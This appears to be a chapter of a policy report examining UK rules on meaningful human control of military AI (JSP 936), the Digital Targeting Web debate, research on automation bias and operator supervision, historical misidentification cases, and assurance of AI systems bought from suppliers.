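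## What the rules on human control require

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence commits itself to "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement", throughout a system's life. It sets no fixed rule for decisions such as when the driverless supply vehicle may switch to its combat mode, or how much it may then do without human approval.

### The British formula

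The MOD wants meaningful human control, which means that people determine what a system does and answer for it. It expects to achieve this through context-appropriate human involvement, which can differ in form from one system to the next. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024), a reply to a committee of peers that had examined AI in weapons, gives the fullest explanation. Human involvement there covers every point at which authorised, qualified and experienced people, some of them in other parts of the MOD or outside it, use their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system. What is appropriate depends on factors including the system's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks in its behaviour. The MOD suggests that a battle at sea or a high-speed air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban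 area would.

British policy does not require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy radar vehicles in a 10 km square of desert during the next hour, and the drone finds one and attacks it without further approval. The attack could comply with the policy if the commander had good reason to think there were no civilians in the square, tests had shown that the drone recognises radars reliably, and the drone could not leave the area.

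Suppose an officer at a headquarters approves 80 strikes in an hour, each based on a map reference and a confidence score. This satisfies the strike-by-strike rule, because a person has approved every strike. But the officer has an average of 45 seconds for each one and no other information to check it against. British policy might forbid this, because it requires human control to be meaningful.

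Military writers often say a person is "in the loop" if they must approve an action before it happens, and "on the loop" if they watch and can step in. The British formula allows either arrangement. It also appears to allow a system to act for a time with nobody watching, provided that people have set tight enough limits beforehand. The MOD has not published a minimum level of human control, such as a number of seconds per decision or a class of target that always needs approval. Without a minimum to measure against, a team has to argue that it complies, much as it argues in a safety case that a risk is tolerable.

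### Where people can exercise control

Control over the desert drone begins with its engineers, who decide which objects it can select as targets and what it does if it loses contact with its operator. If they do not give it the ability to select people as targets, an operator cannot order it to find and attack them.

Someone then sets limits for the mission. JSP 936 requires teams to have measures to constrain a system's behaviour, and the Ministry of Defence mentions limits on place, time and function. A limit on function could be a list of permitted targets.

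The commander's choice of time limit can greatly change the risk of a mistake, even when the software stays the same. Suppose the square is empty at launch, five civilian vehicles an hour then drive into it, and the drone mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for radars. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 10 per cent in a one-hour mission and about 45 per cent in a six-hour mission.

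When commanders authorise a mission, they judge that the target is military and that the likely harm to civilians is not excessive. They can use only what they know at launch, so the judgement becomes less reliable as the mission goes on. An operator supervising the mission can correct for this if there is time and a working link. For example, an operator who needs 12 seconds to check the picture can abort a bad attack if a drone circles for 20 seconds before it dives, but is unlikely to manage it if the drone dives after 5. If an enemy jams the link, the operator cannot abort at all, and the drone follows the response its engineers chose months earlier.

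Limits set in advance still apply when communications are jammed, but they depend on predictions about what the drone will meet. Supervisors can act on more recent information, though their control is the first to fail when a battle speeds up or communications are lost. A team that relies on only one of these has little protection when it fails. In its reply to the peers, the Ministry of Defence described a "layered approach" of controls before, during and after use. The controls after use include investigations and system updates, which cannot help anyone hurt in a first strike but may prevent another.

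### The evidence a team must produce

Under JSP 936, a team must analyse how it divides tasks between people and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The Ministry of Defence wants this analysis to provide evidence for the ethical principles, safety cases and legal reviews. The analysis should also explain what people do to keep the system safe and prevent bias, and how the design helps them.

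The analysis must also show that there is no "accountability gap", in which everyone involved can blame someone else. Suppose the vehicle-spotting software marks a bus as a troop carrier and a commander orders a strike on it. The commander relied on the analyst, the analyst relied on good test results, and the testers had no footage of buses from that region. The MOD holds that the operator is not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves. Those who govern the project must therefore name the people responsible for each contribution to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. For every agreed use, the team must also state where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable.

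A team could formally close the gap by making one officer accountable for a system that acts too fast for the officer to influence. The MOD requires people to remain "in control of" the system's effects as well as accountable for them, so an approver would have grounds to reject this arrangement. To do so, the approver would need evidence of what the officer can do in the time available, a question addressed by the experiments in the next section.

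When the use of a system changes, the team must re-examine how people exercise control. For example, when the vehicle-spotting software moves from the archive to live targeting, the allocation of tasks could stay the same on paper, with the software suggesting and a person checking. But the trainer using the archive can take all afternoon over a doubtful clip, while an analyst in a headquarters may have a few seconds.

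The MOD calls it "essential" that training cover edge cases that put the combined team of people and machines under stress, so that the usual division of tasks breaks down and the team has to go back to older ways of working. For the analysts, this could be an exercise in which the software fails halfway through and they have to finish the search by eye. The aim is to teach people when to trust the system and when to doubt it. Unlike the analysis of tasks, covering such cases in training is not compulsory, because the MOD does not use the word "must".

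Teams developing military equipment must also follow the MOD's established process for human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. A footnote in JSP 936 states that this process and its supporting standard do not specifically address AI, so engineers have to adapt the process. This is hardest where people and AI learn from each other during training, because testing either alone no longer shows how they behave together. The MOD requires such human-AI teams to be assured case by case.

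### An air-defence system in three modes

In an example with invented figures, a warship's missile defence system detects a missile 12 km away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second. The missile will hit in 40 seconds. The system takes 4 seconds to track and classify it and must fire at least 6 seconds before impact, which leaves 30 seconds for a decision.

In manual mode, the system displays the missile and an operator decides whether to fire. If each decision takes 10 seconds, the operator can deal with three missiles, so three get no response if six arrive together.

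In supervised mode, the system selects its own targets and fires after a 10-second countdown unless the operator stops it. Six countdowns can run at once, so the system can respond to every missile, but the operator then has 10 seconds to check six tracks, less than two seconds each.

In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets conditions the crew set earlier. For example, the crew might set it to fire at any object flying towards the ship at over 250 metres a second, below 50 metres, without a friendly identification signal. The height limit protects an airliner cruising at 10,000 metres. A friendly jet flying low and fast with a broken transmitter could meet every condition. Its pilot's best protection is an earlier decision to keep friendly aircraft out of that airspace.

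| Mode | What the captain decides beforehand | What happens when a missile appears | How a person can prevent a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | When the operator may open fire | The operator decides whether to fire | Withhold approval |
| Supervised | The target conditions and the length of the countdown | The system selects the target and fires unless the operator objects | Stop the countdown |
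| Automatic | The target conditions, the area covered and when to switch the system on | The system selects the target and fires | Switch the system off in time |

If the missile flies three times as fast, it hits the ship about 13 seconds after detection. After tracking and the time reserved for firing, only about 3 seconds remain, which is too short for a person to make a 10-second decision. A 10-second countdown would end after the missile had hit. The captain therefore has to choose the mode before knowing what the enemy will fire. The team must analyse the tasks in all three modes, and should also analyse the changes between them, because a ship that enters a busy port in automatic mode could be very dangerous.

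Existing air defences work in a similar way. According to POST, automatic air defences have been in use for over 20 years, and one report put the number of countries with them at 89. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the Lords committee that crews have operated air defences, including the Phalanx guns on British ships, within "certain control parameters" for decades. A strict strike-by-strike rule would therefore forbid a form of defence that many armed forces rely on, which is a strong argument for the British formula. The argument is weaker for weapons used against targets such as lorries, which may be carrying ammunition or civilian goods. An incoming missile has no civilians on board, and very little else flies like one.

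### The Lords committee and the government's reply

In *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December 2023, the Lords committee accepted that context-appropriate control was difficult to define, and a minimum difficult to set, because much depends on the operator's training, the system's complexity, and when, where and for how long it runs. The committee still wanted the government to build human control into every stage of a system's life, particularly when it selects and attacks targets. It also asked the government to demonstrate that AI weapons would be under enough control to comply with the law of war, and that its legal reviews could cope with weapons that keep learning after deployment.

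The government accepted much of this. On training, the peers wanted operators to understand a system's workings and limits well enough to override it with confidence. The Ministry of Defence agreed, adding that operators would not need an engineer's knowledge. It said it had already committed to exploring a distinct trade for operators of military AI, with licences and regular recertification where appropriate.

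The government refused to define autonomous weapons. The committee had proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention. "Partially" autonomous weapons would have varying degrees of autonomy in these functions. The government's main objection was that others would use any official British definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which it saw as a threat to UK defence interests. It also objected that the definitions described what a weapon could do but left out the controls around it. Under those definitions, the warship's system might count as fully autonomous because it has an automatic mode, even if the crew only ever used the manual one.

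Lawyers could probably answer the objection about controls by defining ways of using a weapon instead of types of weapon. The diplomatic objection seems to matter more. The MOD included a working definition of an autonomous system in JSP 936 in November 2024, so it can evidently write one when no treaty is at stake. Without a definition of autonomous weapons, an MP who asks how many the UK has cannot expect a clear answer.

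The government also declined to promise the annual figures on AI spending that the peers had requested. It replied that AI is usually one part of a larger programme, and compared the task to working out the value of the AI in a smartphone. The line for AI and autonomy in the 2026 investment plan partly meets the request, but it shows planned spending rather than what the MOD has spent.

JSP 936 has been the main result since then. The government had promised it for early 2024, but it appeared that November. It gives teams specific duties on accountability and the division of tasks, which is much of what the committee wanted in principle. The committee also wanted the government to demonstrate control to Parliament, and there is less evidence that it has done so. The MOD appears not to have published an analysis of tasks for any AI weapon, even in outline. The committee had warned that ministers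 must not use secrecy to avoid accountability, and the government replied that it would share suitable information about classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms".

### The dispute over the Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is a planned £1.8 billion network that will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. On 13 November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation, reported that slides about the network contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published the same day, raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties, and criticised the MOD for failing to record civilian harm. Overton writes for Action on Armed Violence, a charity that studies the harm weapons do.

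Targeting has many steps, and it is unclear from the slogan which of them would be autonomous. Software might match two reports of the same tank, pass its position to an artillery unit, suggest a weapon or give the order to fire. Few people would object to software that saves a clerk from retyping map references, but more would object if it could order fire without human approval.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets more specific requirements of its own in *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which describes the project's problems to companies that might solve them. One of its guiding principles, "Assume automation; prove trust", calls for designs that can operate at machine speed, with explanations and permanent audit trails. The MOD wants the network to identify possible targets automatically and present them to users. But where AI ranks targets and recommends action,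 people must stay in the loop, and human operators check the AI's output against the rules of engagement. These requirements are good evidence that the principle is not a plan for strikes without human approval.

One of these requirements is badly worded. It keeps people in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which literally means that people assist and machines decide. The rest of the passage, in which AI gives recommendations to commanders, suggests that the writer meant the opposite. But a supplier could cite the sentence to justify a system that makes the decisions itself, which few ministers would defend, so the MOD would do well to correct it.

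The documents show that the MOD wants to automate much of the targeting process and keep people checking the targets that AI proposes. They do not show a plan to let the network attack on its own. Critics infer that the check will become a formality at the speed the MOD wants. The MOD could help to settle this by publishing a version of the JSP 936 task analysis for the network, including how many targets an operator would check in an hour and what information would be on the screen.

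In August 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*. The paper cites reports of nearly 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 48 seconds. One European general wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. Officers can examine a fixed target months before a war, so these figures do not prove that people had only seconds to decide.

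Extra staff can also make time for people to check planned strikes. If an analyst spent 10 minutes on each of the general's 3,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could arrange that if it considered the check important. But extra operators on the warship could not create more time before a single fast missile hits. Speed is therefore a much better reason to automate last-second defence than to automate the approval of planned strikes. Moving targets fall somewhere between the two.

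According to the UK Defence Journal, RUSI also criticised the project team's principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI's researchers argued that safeguards slow a process down because they add steps, even when software carries them out. That is true compared with having no check at all, but an automated check could be faster than the present manual one, for example if software compared a target with a list of protected hospitals in a second. The principle becomes dangerous when a safeguard cannot be made fast, such as a lawyer's judgement on a doubtful target, because a team that takes the principle literally may drop the safeguard. Some of the practitioners RUSI interviewed already doubted the need for rigorous safeguards when fighting enemies who ignore such rules.

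The same paper predicts that in a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders would authorise most strikes, because ministers and senior officers could not keep up. This would satisfy even a rule that a person must approve each strike, but people with less experience and a narrower view of the war would be making decisions that could cause serious civilian harm or escalation. Four technology and defence companies, including Thales and Leonardo, supported the research. RUSI says it keeps its independence, and the criticism of the project does not obviously serve those companies' interests.

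RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* appeared on 3 November, ten days before the Bureau's report. Its author, Noah Sylvia, also worked on the August paper. Sylvia thinks the project is a strong concept with good foundations, but is mainly concerned about whether the MOD can deliver it. The government has committed to a first usable version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. The paper's recommendations include testing at realistic scale and addressing the shortage of digital skills, including in the organisations responsible for assurance. Sylvia also wants the MOD to "balance assurance with operational pace" by using methods that suit frequent software updates.

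A software update can affect human control by changing what an operator sees or how long a check takes. The Ministry of Defence's Challenge Book proposes continuous automatic reviews of each change, so that the officials responsible for safety can understand new risks without a long assurance process. Such reviews can probably detect that an update has removed a warning from the screen, but they are less likely to detect that analysts have stopped reading the warnings.

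### Flexible control or a fixed legal rule

The case for flexible control rests largely on situations like the warship's. A crew under massed attack may not survive if someone has to approve every shot. Similarly, if attacking drones need permission before each strike, an enemy can defeat a whole fleet by jamming the link. Under flexible rules, a commander could let the drones continue for ten minutes against a narrow class of target in an area with no civilians. The Ministry of Defence adds that some adversaries are unlikely to accept similar restraint and may use treaties to hold back British research while ignoring them at home.

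Supporters of a fixed rule want soldiers, suppliers and courts to know in advance what is forbidden, and the word "appropriate" is too vague to tell them much. In a Computer Weekly report, the campaign group Drone Wars UK described the MOD's claims about AI weapons as "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Its director, Chris Cole, argued that faster targeting erodes oversight and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". "Inevitably" goes too far, since better identification could also prevent mistakes. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because an officer under pressure can find something in the context that seems to justify less control, and people are most likely to misjudge under pressure.

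The MOD might also be able to remove people from targeting decisions without a new policy, because its present formula is flexible and does not require a person to approve each strike. Barrientos reports in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that Al Carns, then armed forces minister, suggested in 2026 that exceptional circumstances might make this necessary. One news report of a minister's remark is weak evidence of a new policy.

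A fixed rule can treat different weapons differently. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably. It has also urged them to regulate the rest by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate, and by requiring human supervision. Such a rule would let a navy keep its automatic missile defences but prevent an army from sending out a drone to choose which people to kill. The UK could adopt similar minimums in its own policy without waiting for a treaty, for example by always requiring human approval for attacks in towns. This would reduce its freedom to act in rare emergencies, but approvers would have a definite requirement to check.

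### The UK in international talks

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017. The UK submitted papers to the group in 2018 and 2020 that set out the idea of human control across a weapon's whole life. In its 2024 reply to the Lords committee, the Ministry of Defence said that existing law prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the committee. It opposed autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, but resisted definitions that might lead to a new treaty. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already called for a binding treaty by 2026.

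The experts' work was due to go to a review conference of the convention in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. This makes a strict treaty hard to reach in Geneva, whatever position the UK takes.

On 20 October 2026, the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran answered an MP's question about how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The answer, published as UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), described efforts to build understanding of the risks and of practical ways to reduce them. Kumaran said the UK had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI and a series of international meetings on its responsible use, and was working with NATO allies. The answer did not mention the Geneva talks or a treaty. The UN resolution does not replace either, because it asked the Secretary-General to report mainly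 on uses of military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons.

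## How well people supervise military AI in practice

British policy relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes, so it matters how many they catch. The hypothetical detector from the section on testing finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. If drones film 10,000 vehicles and 50 are military, it produces an average of 47.5 correct alerts and 199 false ones, so about four alerts in five are false.

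An analyst then checks every alert and confirms 90 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. About 32 per cent of the confirmed targets are civilian vehicles. If rushing leads the analyst to confirm 30 per cent of the false alerts, the civilian share rises to about 58 per cent.

| Check on the alerts | Military vehicles on the target list | Civilian vehicles on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
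|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 199 | 81% |
| Careful analyst | 42.8 | 19.9 | 32% |
| Hurried analyst | 42.8 | 59.7 | 58% |

Even the hurried check removes most of the false alerts. But if an analyst rejects nine in ten of them, almost a third of the remaining alerts are still false. To cut that share to 5 per cent, the analyst would have to reject about 99 per cent of the false alerts. Checking alerts also can't find the 2.5 military vehicles that the detector missed.

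### Experiments with AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the UK. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers randomly described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively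 tested or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners are wary of AI, that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. The claim about beginners is doubtful, because they changed their answers more often than the most knowledgeable people did.

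Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the advice may be right, so the figures on accuracy are more useful. Among people who had done badly when practising, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent and 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such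 as age, sex and practice scores.

Neither figure could replace the 10 per cent in the example of the careful analyst, because a participant who chose the wrong answer before seeing the AI's advice, and then kept it, does not count as having followed the AI. In a headquarters, that person would have confirmed a false target.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would mean that both groups trusted the AI too little far more often than too much. However, this measure appears to be inflated. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis contains 516, nearly all of them, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and to count keeping that answer as a rejection.

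Too little trust in an automated system can kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The cadets may have done better partly because their education includes AI and military decision-making, but the experiment cannot prove this. They were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against the public's 52 per cent. They also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Random assignment makes such experiments good at showing how a change in the advice affects people's answers, but they are a poor guide to error rates in war because no participant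 is exhausted or under fire. This experiment also could not measure failures to act when the AI gave no warning.

### The Patriot battery and the RAF Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

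The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, following the rules for self-defence.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot could also have used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The transponder's missing reply may have looked like confirmation of the threat, although the computer already used it as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. The other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should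 have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, crews were trained "to trust the Patriot system", to react quickly and to engage early. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

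The Patriot crew had a minute, at least six times as long as participants in the experiments had to look at each aircraft. The crew could have used that time better with a working link to headquarters. Waiting was also risky, because if the target had been a real missile, it might have killed them.

An inquiry like this can trace how several failures combined, which a survey cannot do. But it can't show how often supervision fails, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly ignores a false alarm. The Patriot also used programmed criteria rather than machine learning. A crew would face much the same difficulty with a learned model, but investigators might find it harder to work out why the model had chosen the wrong label.

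### Disputed cases from recent wars

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Most accounts of what went wrong therefore come from unnamed officials and remain allegations.

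Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir, then put it on a list of recommended targets. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst reportedly recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

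Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who said human analysts had missed changes in the images and public information about the school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes officials who told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime". People could have created the outdated record, and others could then have trusted the software too much to question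 it. A human may well have made the final decision, as retired general David Petraeus believes, but that would have offered little protection if the human saw only the old label.

Early reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza, alleged that officers had only seconds to check each suggested target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting that points instead to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Cole and Wilkinson note that Israel denies the allegations about its use of the system. If commanders accept too low a level of confidence, giving officers more time to check targets will not fix the problem.

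### What British trials have published

The British Army tested a prototype of ASGARD, its targeting network, during Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in May 2025. AI in the network identifies and ranks targets using information from drones, radars or human observers, and suggests weapons, according to a Janes report quoted in Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*. General Sir Roly Walker, then head of the Army, said a process that might once have taken hours or even days now took "seconds or minutes".

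The British Army reported better targeting precision and much shorter decision times. A government press release, *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, also claimed better accuracy, but neither source gave a figure for accuracy. The MOD appears not to have published the number of false targets the AI suggested or the number of these that soldiers rejected.

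Without those figures, it is unclear whether any of the time saving came from shorter checks. Suppose it once took three hours to pass a report between headquarters and ten minutes to check the target. If a network passes the report in one minute, the total falls to 11 minutes even if the check takes as long as before. The total could fall to 30 seconds only if the check were shortened too.

A later trial raises a similar question about workload. In Texas in March 2026, one operator simultaneously controlled sensors, uncrewed platforms, equipment for marking targets and ground-launched missiles, according to *Dstl develops first smart find and strike system for faster battlefield decisions*. The trial showed, as intended, that equipment from different suppliers could exchange standard messages. A separate test is needed to find out whether an operator would notice an error in one system while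 busy with another.

The MOD could measure how well analysts supervise the detector by planting known errors in an exercise. Suppose it plants 100 false alerts and analysts confirm 10 of them. The true rate at which they confirm false alerts could plausibly lie between about 5 and 18 per cent, even if the alerts are independent. With the other figures from the opening example, between 19 and 45 per cent of the target list would be wrong. A useful estimate would need many more planted alerts, and they would have to look like the detector's real mistakes. Analysts would also behave more naturally if they did not know which exercise contained the planted alerts.

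### What helps people catch errors

Independent information has the strongest support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. In the opening example, suppose a second analyst checks everything the first one confirms, with the same 90 and 10 per cent rates. If their errors are independent, about 5 per cent of the final list is wrong, though they miss about four more military vehicles. If both look at the same blurred image and make the same mistakes, 32 per cent of the list is still wrong.

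Adding explanations to the screen is less reliable. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A general label such as "extensively tested" can also increase it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had this label, although its advice was no more likely to be right. With a specific warning, such as "not tested in snow", an analyst would at least know when to be suspicious. In both aircraft experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. This is a sensible precaution, but the researchers did not compare it with showing the advice first, so its benefit is unproven.

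The evidence suggests that training may help. The cadets did better than the public, and the Tornado inquiry found that a lack of practice with false alarms was part of the problem. A training card developed with Dstl, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, describes an argument by Heather Roff and David Danks that predictable behaviour is enough reason to trust a simple tool. They think operators of a system that adapts need a deeper understanding of how it makes decisions. That may help an operator anticipate the system's failures, but even an expert on Maven could not have known from the software alone that a barracks had become a school.

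There is less direct evidence for limits on workload. In the nine-country experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time, showed more obscured aircraft and always came last, so the effect of time pressure is unclear. Following the advice may also have been reasonable when a feature was completely hidden. Neither aircraft experiment tested a maximum number of alerts per hour.

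The arithmetic still gives a reason to set one. If the roughly 247 alerts in the example arrive over an eight-hour shift, one analyst has nearly two minutes for each, but if they arrive within an hour, the analyst has less than 15 seconds. Engineers could reduce the load by making the detector more selective. If it found 90 per cent of military vehicles instead of 95, and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the others instead of 2, the analyst would have about 95 alerts to check and, at the careful rates, about 11 per cent of the list would be wrong. But the detector would miss five military vehicles instead of 2.5, which a commander under attack might not accept.

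Staff cuts can cancel out such gains. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps, using Maven, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. A team that small has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

Better detectors can make people less watchful too. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is a poor reason to choose a worse detector. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the analyst became so complacent that he confirmed 30 per cent of false alarms, about 12 per cent of the list would be wrong, compared with 32 per cent for the original detector and a careful analyst.

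Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Civilian casualties, in his experience, often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI could speed up such errors. He also said that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Checks after a strike can reveal false targets that every earlier check missed, provided someone records what the weapon hit. Action on Armed Violence accuses the MOD of not keeping records of civilian harm. Without such records, the department cannot tell how often its analysts are wrong.

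## Assuring AI bought from companies and allies

If the Army buys its vehicle-spotting software from a company instead of building it, JSP 936 requires the same level of confidence, but the MOD's testers have much less information. They may not see the footage used to train the model, its internal workings, or the tests it failed before the company put it on sale. If the software runs on the company's servers, the company can also replace the model at any time, and the testers' results would then apply to a version the Army no longer uses.

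Missing information about training data can spoil even a test that the MOD runs itself. Suppose the testers use 1,000 published images, 600 of which were in the model's training data. The model labels all 600 correctly because it was trained on them, but only 85 per cent of the other 400. Its overall score is 94 per cent, which overstates its accuracy on new images by nine percentage points. If the testers knew which images the company had used, they could leave them out. Otherwise they need images that the company has never had.

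### Suppliers' duties

Suppliers' duties under JSP 936 mostly take effect through contracts, so MOD teams have to write them in. Some are compulsory and others only recommended:

| Subject | Requirement | Force | What the Army might ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The supplier shows that it has the people, processes and experience for the intended use | Must | Records of earlier safety-related projects |
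| Outside components | The supplier gives compelling reasons why software from elsewhere does not undermine confidence in the AI | Must | The origin of any public model it built on |
| Data provenance | The team assures and documents the origin of all training and test data, and its legal and ethical compliance | Must | A list of every source of footage, with licences |
| Through-life access | The contract considers access to data, algorithms and models, and who owns them | Should | A copy of the model and the right to retrain it |
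| Foreign export controls | The team assesses whether another country's rules restrict the data, algorithms or models | Should | A list of parts that need an American licence |

The requirement on outside components is hard to meet because most developers build on public software. A supplier might start with a vision model that a university trained on millions of internet images, then train it further on drone footage. The supplier can compare digital fingerprints to prove that its copy matches the file the university published, but this does not show that the university's images were free of poisoned examples.

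Export controls and access to a model and its training data matter most when relations with a supplier or its government break down, but they are the two subjects on which JSP 936 only makes recommendations. The policy states that contracts "should consider" access, so a team that considers it and decides that it costs too much has complied. CSIS incorrectly describes this access as a right under the policy.

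The Ministry of Defence (MOD) warns that its own teams may have to set up extra assurance where a supplier's evidence falls short. The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook* describes the evidence the MOD expects from suppliers, and the law firm Burges Salmon considers it an important guide to those expectations.

### The Powell and Oswald framework

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, proposed that supplier and customer assemble the evidence together. In the summer of 2023, they interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. One official called data provenance the "biggest issue" with bought-in AI. Concerns about copyright kept some suppliers from being fully open about their data.

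The framework is built around a system card, which covers the model and what surrounds it, such as the screen an analyst uses, where engineers often put safeguards. The card has six parts:

1. a summary for senior decision-makers, naming the people who fill in and review the card;
2. the system's purpose and legal basis, and any alternatives to AI that the agency considered;
3. the supply chain, including the origin of the data, hardware, computing power and models;
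4. performance and security;
5. ethical considerations, such as fairness and privacy;
6. plans for monitoring, updates and the next review.

The agency completes the second part without the supplier. To document the supply chain, the agency and the supplier would record who carried out each stage of development and name a contact at each organisation. The performance section needs error rates at different alert thresholds and reasons for choosing those measures. Security evidence could include red-team reports.

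Powell and Oswald wanted evidence behind each entry because an ordinary model card rarely separates evidence from claims. One official complained that people could "just write down an opinion". Agency staff with technical, legal and ethical expertise would then review the card, separately from the people who filled it in. Interviewees doubted that agencies had enough of these experts, but generally did not think independent oversight bodies were an integral part of the process. If a supplier withholds information, the agency fills the gap as well as it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The framework leaves open whether a refusal to reveal training data should rule a supplier out.

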